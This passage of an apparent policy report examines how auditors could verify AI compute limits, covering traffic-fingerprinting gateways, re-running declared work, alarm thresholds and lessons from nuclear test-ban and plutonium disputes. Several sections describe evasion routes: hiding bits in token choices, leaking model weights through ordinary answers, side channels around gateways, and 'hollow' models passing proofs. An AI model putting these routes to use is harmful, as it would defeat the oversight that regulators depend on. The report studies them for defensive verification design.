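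Inspectors may be able to set much tighter tolerances for inference. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, the apparent randomness of chip arithmetic has forced auditors to accept approximate matches, which a developer could exploit, for example by adding unreported requests to a batch. But in tests of two widely used inference programs, an auditor with the right information could reproduce the outputs exactly. The outputs can change with the conditions under which the program runs, so the tolerance an auditor needs depends partly on how much the developer logs.

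### Checking the data that leaves a site

Several proposals from 2026 would spot-check the data centre's connections instead of its chips. Hidden training is less useful if the developer can't get the results out, so the auditor would record all traffic and later ask the developer to explain random pieces of it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway device for spot-checking workloads. The device taps every cable between the chips and the outside world and sends the auditor only hashes of the traffic, while the developer stores the traffic itself. When the auditor selects a hash, the developer must supply the matching data to a secure facility, where the declared computation is re-run to test whether it would have produced that data.

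The same formula gives the number of checks needed. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the site handles. This assumes that a check always recognises a false record.

The gateway also removes places to hide a message by overwriting unused or arbitrary fields in each data packet and sending packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries little information. Passive splitters in the optical cables let each side check what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built and tested the complete device.

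*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* presents a similar design, in which the auditor picks a random output and tests how well a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it. A token that the computation predicts with certainty can't carry a hidden message, but if two options are equally likely, the developer can hide one bit by choosing between them. The total number of bits that could be hidden this way across all outputs limits how much unexplained information can leave the site.

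To protect trade secrets, the developer could do the re-run inside an enclosure the auditor controls, or the auditor could do it inside one the developer controls. A third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs. But Kimpson and colleagues cite work in which a "hollow" model passed such proofs for inference while using little compute.

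This approach limits the number of bits leaving the site, which network equipment can count directly, so the auditor no longer has to estimate utilisation or convert energy into operations. The smallest amount of hidden compute that the auditor could reliably detect does not matter, because the developer could do any number of unexplained operations as long as the results stayed inside.

The remaining leak can be large. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied how an attacker could hide a stolen model in ordinary answers. From their results, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that re-running reduces the hidden capacity from about 17 bits per token to 0.1. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. If the 48,000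 chips in the running example served customers at the same rate, they could send out the example's 500-billion-parameter model, which is also one terabyte at 16 bits per parameter, in just under ten days. These worst cases assume that every chip is fully used and that the developer controls every answer. Exactly reproducible inference could push the leak towards zero.

Cankaya and colleagues leave several other gaps open:

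- Hidden work can continue inside the site, and a short message about its results may be valuable.
- Nothing limits the information that customers' requests could carry into the site.
- The developer could use radio signals, power lines or heat to get around the gateway, so the site also needs physical monitoring.
- Staged hardware failures could carry about 1,000 bits a day.

Cankaya and colleagues suggest additional checks to find hidden work inside the site, such as taps between the chips and throughput accounting, so auditors would still need some form of compute total. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* instead proposes keeping the chips busy with specified tasks. If developers had to prove that more than 95% of their computation went to these tasks, less than 5% would be left for secret work. However, such a proof only establishes the minimum amount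 of work the chips did, so the auditor would also need to know the site's full capacity.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues, conversely, that totals such as a model's overall training compute are too coarse to rule out covert development. Both criticisms seem right, and nuclear inspectors have long combined the two kinds of evidence.

### Combining spot checks with totals

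*Material Accountability and Its Verification* (Avenhaus and Nakicenovic, 1975) analyses the two parts of the IAEA's system together. A plant's operator reports its measurements, and inspectors independently re-measure a random sample of items. If the difference between the two sets of figures is within a threshold, inspectors accept all the operator's data and use it to calculate the plant's material balance. They investigate if either the difference or the balance exceeds its threshold.

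An operator can therefore take material in two ways. It can report honest figures and hope the gap in the balance passes for measurement error, or it can falsify figures so the balance closes and hope the sample misses the false entries. It can also combine the two.

If the errors in the two tests are independent, the operator escapes only if both miss, so

total detection probability = 1 − (chance that the balance misses × chance that the item checks miss).

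The false alarm probabilities combine in the same way:

total false alarm probability = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the probabilities for the balance and the item checks. For a total of 5% divided equally, each test is allowed about 2.5%.

Avenhaus and Nakicenovic apply this to a reprocessing plant near Buffalo, New York, where σ for a six-month balance was 4.1 kg of plutonium. By these formulas, if an operator takes 10 kg without falsifying anything, inspectors detect it about 69% of the time. If the operator instead takes 5 kg without falsification and 5 kg with it, and the item checks have the same σ, detection falls to about 41% because the amount each test could detect is smaller. The operator's best strategy is to split the total roughly in proportion to each test's σ, and inspectors should plan for that split.

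The two tests are not quite independent, because both use the operator's data. In the Buffalo example, Avenhaus and Nakicenovic found that ignoring this made almost no difference. That may not hold for compute, where an auditor might use the same faulty reference chips to re-run jobs and to estimate energy per operation. Even with correlated errors, the total false alarm probability is at most the sum of the two tests' probabilities, and the combined detection probability is at least that of the better test.

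A developer can hide work by leaving it out of the declaration, which creates a gap, or by covering it with a false job, which a re-run can expose. In the running example, the developer hides 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the check on the total has a 5% false alarm probability. The auditor also re-runs 17 pieces of declared work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. For simplicity, we assume these re-runs make no mistakes.

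| How the developer hides the work | Comparison of totals | 17 re-runs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All left undeclared | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| All covered by false jobs | 5% | 95% | 96% |
| Half each way | 50% | 80% | 90% |

With 30 re-runs instead of 17, the chance of detection is about 95% or higher however the developer divides the work. If each re-run has a 0.1% false mismatch rate, the total false alarm probability rises from 5% to about 8%, so the auditor would have to raise one of the thresholds slightly to stay at 5%.

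Avenhaus and Nakicenovic prefer to keep the two tests separate rather than merge them into a single score, because inspectors can then see where a discrepancy came from. In a compute audit, a failed re-run points to a particular job. An unexplained gap when the re-runs pass points to work missing from the declaration or a wrong utilisation estimate.

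## What should follow an alarm

An alarm shows only that the gap exceeded the tolerance. When violations are rare, most alarms at the conventional threshold are false, so an agency that treated every alarm as proof of a violation would mostly accuse honest developers. Because ignoring every alarm would make the tolerance useless, the agency needs responses that fall short of an accusation. For each response, it needs enough evidence to justify the harm to a developer who turns out to be honest.

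### Alarms, unresolved discrepancies and findings

An alarm justifies questions and a second measurement, and a 5% error rate is acceptable because a mistake costs little more than staff time.

An unresolved discrepancy is a gap that remains after the developer has explained what it can and the auditor has measured again, but is too small or uncertain to prove a violation. It justifies closer inspection, because dropping the matter would reward developers for keeping bad records. Treating it as a violation would punish the developer for the auditor's poor measurements.

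A finding of violation is a formal conclusion that the developer broke the rule. Other governments may respond with sanctions or leave the agreement, so the chance of a mistake has to be far smaller than 5%. A large gap isn't enough by itself, since the chips may have run permitted experiments that someone forgot to declare, which would break the reporting rule but not a limit on training. To show that the developer broke a training limit, the auditor needs evidence of what the undeclared work was, such as a job log or a saved copy of a model.

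### A two-stage audit

An agency can reach a low error rate without giving up much detection by measuring twice. Suppose the first audit uses the conventional tolerance of 1.645σ, with 5% false alarms and 95% detection of 3.29σ. After an alarm, the auditor measures the same month again by an independent method with half the error, and allows only a 0.1% false alarm probability. The threshold for the re-measurement is

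3.09 × 0.5σ = 1.545σ, or 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An honest developer now faces a false finding only if both measurements are wrong:

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 0.005%.

If a developer hides 3.29σ, the re-measured gap exceeds its threshold with probability Φ((3.29 − 1.545) ÷ 0.5) = Φ(3.49), or 99.98%. The probability of detection across both measurements is therefore 0.95 × 0.9998, which is still about 95%. A single audit with the original error and a 0.005% false alarm probability would catch the same developer only 27% of the time.

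For the agency with 1,200 audits a year, the first stage still produces about 59 false alarms a year, but a false finding occurs only about once in 17 years. The agency pays for the better measurement in only about 70 audits a year. But re-measurement can't recover a violation that the first audit missed, and it misses some of the smaller violations that the first audit caught, so detection of 2σ violations falls from 64% to 52%.

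The agency can also use the re-measurement to define an unresolved discrepancy. Suppose the agency closes the case if the re-measured gap is below 0.82σ (2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP), the level that 5% of honest re-measurements exceed. Gaps between 0.82σ and 1.545σ remain unresolved. For simplicity, the table treats any larger gap as a finding.

| Result of one monthly audit | Honest developer | Developer hiding 1σ | Developer hiding 3.29σ |
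|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 95% | 74% | 5% |
| Alarm, then case closed | 4.75% | 9.4% | under 0.01% |
| Alarm, then unresolved | 0.245% | 13% | 0.02% |
| Alarm, then finding | 0.005% | 3.6% | 95% |

### When both measurements share an error

Multiplying the two false alarm probabilities is correct only if the errors are independent. Suppose the auditor re-measures with better meters but keeps the same assumed utilisation. In the running example, this might halve the random error from 4% to 2% but leave the systematic error at 3%. The total error is then √(2² + 3²) = 3.6%, instead of the 2.5% the auditor planned for.

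If the auditor still uses the threshold for a 2.5% error, the chance of a false finding is about 0.5%, a hundred times the intended rate. The agency would make about six false findings a year instead of one every 17 years. An auditor who knows about the shared error can raise the second threshold to 3.09 × 3.6%, or 11% of the measured total. The chance of a false finding then falls to about 0.05%, still ten times the intended rate, and the chance of detecting a 3.29σ violation drops to about 90%.

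The result is worse for the honest developer from the earlier example, whose chips run at 40% when the auditor assumes 50%. The re-measurement would confirm nearly all of the developer's monthly false alarms, because it contains the same mistake as the first measurement.

The re-measurement after an alarm should replace the most doubtful assumption in the first audit. If that assumption is about utilisation, the auditor could re-run part of the declared work on the same kind of chip the developer used and time it. Random spot checks would also help.

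### Keeping the records

After an alarm, the auditor has to re-measure the original month from power logs, traffic records and saved data. If the auditor measures the following month instead, a dishonest developer can stop hiding work when it hears about the alarm.

Some privacy measures make this harder. Baker and colleagues suggest storing sensitive data only briefly, perhaps for days, especially when no discrepancies turn up. A monthly audit could easily raise an alarm after the developer has deleted the evidence. Keeping the data longer would cost little. They estimate that storing customers' prompts for a month adds on the order of 0.01% to the cost of processing them, and by the same arithmetic, two years would add about 0.5%. To limit the privacy risk, they suggest that the auditor choose a random sample from hashes of the data and have the developer store only that sample. The developer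 should then keep the sample until the auditor has closed the case.

### Responses, from questions to penalties

Baker and colleagues describe five increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. They give no error rates or prices for these responses, so the figures below come from the running example.

The mildest response to an alarm is a request for clarification. Studies of arms control have found that it helps to have a permanent commission where the parties can discuss such questions. An honest developer loses some staff time and may find a crashed run it forgot to log. But a dishonest one learns what the auditor suspects and can prepare a story, so the auditor should secure the records before asking. The auditor should also accept only explanations it can check. Otherwise a developer could hide work every month and blame crashed runs each time.

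If the explanation doesn't close the gap, the auditor can open a focused investigation and apply its usual methods more intensively, for example by sampling more chips, jobs and employees. Re-running 1% of the month's work at the example site would take about 350,000 chip-hours, or about $700,000 at the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100. They point out that this cost gives developers a reason to keep careful records. But a wealthy developer could exhaust the inspectors by triggering more investigations than they have staff for.

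More intrusive access could expose an honest developer's secrets, and that can't be undone. In a routine confidential test, the auditor would learn only whether the developer complied, but a test that releases a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm. Baker and colleagues would let more people inspect the declarations in stages, starting with the developer's own relevant employees. If necessary, the auditor would eventually read the code. An agency could reserve this more intrusive access for cases that a re-measurement doesn't resolve. An honest developer under monthly audits would then face it about once in 33 years, compared with one alarm every 20 months. But if refusing access had no consequences, a dishonest developer could keep any case unresolved indefinitely. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation.

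In an emergency, the auditor could require the developer to switch off some or all of its chips. At $2 per chip-hour, shutting down all 48,000 chips costs about $2.3 million a day. If every alarm led to a two-week shutdown, an honest developer would lose 2.3% of its chip time, worth about $19 million a year. A shutdown stops hidden training at the declared site, but it doesn't stop training at secret sites or affect a model that the developer has already copied elsewhere. A developer may also keep training during the dispute, betting that the agency won't order such an expensive shutdown.

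The last response is a partial penalty, or a full penalty applied with some probability. Baker and colleagues propose it to deter a developer from splitting one significant violation into several ambiguous ones.

### A developer who stays ambiguous

Suppose a developer hides 1σ, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, every month. If errors are independent, the table above implies about three alarms and one or two unresolved discrepancies a year. If the agency disregards each unresolved case once the next month begins, the developer has a 65% chance of going the whole year without a finding. By then it will have hidden 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for nine training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

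A partial penalty would fall mostly on this developer. If the agency charges a tenth of the full penalty for each unresolved discrepancy, this developer pays about 16% of a full penalty a year on average, while an honest one pays about 0.3%. The agency would still be fining some developers without proof, which those developers may find hard to accept.

Keeping unresolved cases on file and combining them seems better. After three alarms, the auditor can add the three re-measured gaps and test the sum at a 0.1% false alarm probability. This gives about a 65% chance of detecting the hidden work, compared with 14% for each re-measurement alone.

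Fining a developer or adding the gaps together is sound only if the errors don't persist, so the agency should first check its utilisation estimate for that developer.

### The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is an example of states agreeing on a limit but not on how to treat measurement error. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on 3 July 1974 and promised to keep underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons or less. American analysts used seismic waves to estimate the explosive energy, or yield, of Soviet tests.

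They had calibrated their formula mainly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock absorbs much of the seismic energy. The colder rock under the main Soviet site transmits waves better, so the same explosion looked larger there. The US government had evidence of this problem before the treaty. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska in 1965.

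After the United States and the Soviet Union began observing the treaty's limit in 1976, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed a correction for geology, but chose one about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the size of Soviet tests. In March 1987, a presidential report to Congress called a number of Soviet tests "a likely violation" of the treaty.

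The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, disagreed. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method, but all were within the scatter expected from measurement error if the Soviets were complying. The same methods put roughly as many American tests over the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the accusations on a failure to account for differences between the test sites.

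The Heritage Foundation read the evidence differently. In *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, it argued that within a year of the United States lowering its estimates, the Soviets nearly doubled their yields and again appeared to exceed the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that the largest tests in Kazakhstan had grown, but noted a similar pattern before the treaty and suggested that the Soviets might have moved large tests there from the Arctic.

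Analysts also used surface waves as a second measurement. For the largest reading among the nuclear tests of 1976–1986, waves through the Earth's interior gave 176 kilotons, and averaging in the surface-wave estimate lowered the figure to 161. But the analysts had chosen their geological correction to make the two kinds of wave consistent, so the second measurement was not fully independent of the first.

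The official uncertainty was a factor of two, so 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would lie between 75 and 300 kilotons. With the one-sided 5% rule used here for compute, the alarm threshold would be about 270 kilotons. If the uncertainty were a factor of 1.3, which the Office of Technology Assessment thought possible at a calibrated site, the threshold would be about 187 kilotons. The study suggested that a reading of 180 to 190 kilotons was enough to conclude that a violation was likely. That would be a reasonable alarm threshold at a calibrated site, but too low for a finding. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, about 28% of tests at exactly 150 kilotons would produce readings above 185 kilotons.

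The treaty's negotiators agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, because designers can't predict a weapon's yield exactly. This understanding did not cover errors in the other side's measurements, so American officials could tighten their standard for measurement error from a factor of two in 1974 to about 1.3 in the 1980s. In 1988, the director of the US arms control agency treated an unresolved discrepancy as a finding when he defended the charge of likely violations by saying that the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

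Better calibration could have helped much earlier, but the treaty provided for an exchange of test data only after ratification, and senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the measurements. The two countries measured explosions at each other's sites in 1988. According to van der Vink and Paine, an on-site method favoured by the United States put an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, while Soviet seismic measurements gave 140. US officials said the test was within the limit, though they had not allowed Soviet tests the same tolerance. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says these joint experiments led to ratification. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, 14 years after the first reports of excessive yields.

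Van der Vink directed the congressional study and co-wrote the article with Paine, which argues for a complete test ban, so the two accounts are not independent. Even so, the lesson for compute is that states should agree on the tolerance and calibrate the measurements before the first alarm, when neither side knows whom a correction will favour.

The dispute differs from compute audits in some ways. Seismic stations around the world keep recordings of each explosion, so a later calibration can improve old estimates. The rock under a test site stays the same, whereas a software update can change a data centre's utilisation overnight. The developer knows its true utilisation, so it can tell whether the auditor's estimate is too high or too low. The treaty limited each explosion separately, so small excesses did not add up to a larger bomb, while a developer can combine small amounts of hidden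 compute to train one model.

### Missing plutonium at a Japanese fuel plant

The disagreement at Tokai-mura in Japan was about access. A plant there began making plutonium fuel in 1988, and powder soon collected inside its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle plutonium. Lyman reports that by 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for, more than eight times the agency's significant quantity.

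The operator, PNC, had worked with an American laboratory on an instrument to measure the powder without opening the gloveboxes. Its overall uncertainty was about 15%, or roughly 10 kg on a total of 69 kg, so even if all the missing plutonium was stuck in the equipment, the IAEA could not rule out with 95% confidence that someone had taken 8 kg.

The agency wanted PNC to cut open the gloveboxes and measure the powder directly, but PNC refused until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, cleaned out or replaced equipment at a cost of $100 million, and announced in November 1996 that the discrepancy was below 10 kg, which could still have been more than a significant quantity. By then, more than two years had passed since the discrepancy became public and about eight since the plant opened.

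In another case, Japan disclosed in January 2003 that a reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the estimated amount in the fuel it received. A few months later, Japan reduced the figure to 59 kg, attributing the rest to waste and radioactive decay. Lyman questions how anyone could know those amounts so precisely. An auditor would need to check a similar revision from an AI developer, such as a new estimate of past recomputation, against records that the developer could not have changed after the alarm.

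The fuel plant case suggests that an agreement should specify in advance what access follows an unresolved discrepancy, and how soon. Inspectors already knew about the gap but lacked the means to resolve it, so a tighter tolerance would not have helped. By contrast, the British engineers who investigated the Thorp leak had an unambiguous answer about a month after the first anomalous figure.

Delay matters more for compute than for nuclear material. PNC could still recover the powder years later, but a compute auditor has only records. If a developer kept hiding 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month through a two-year dispute, it would accumulate about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. A compute agreement therefore needs a deadline for each response, after which an unresolved case moves automatically to the next response.
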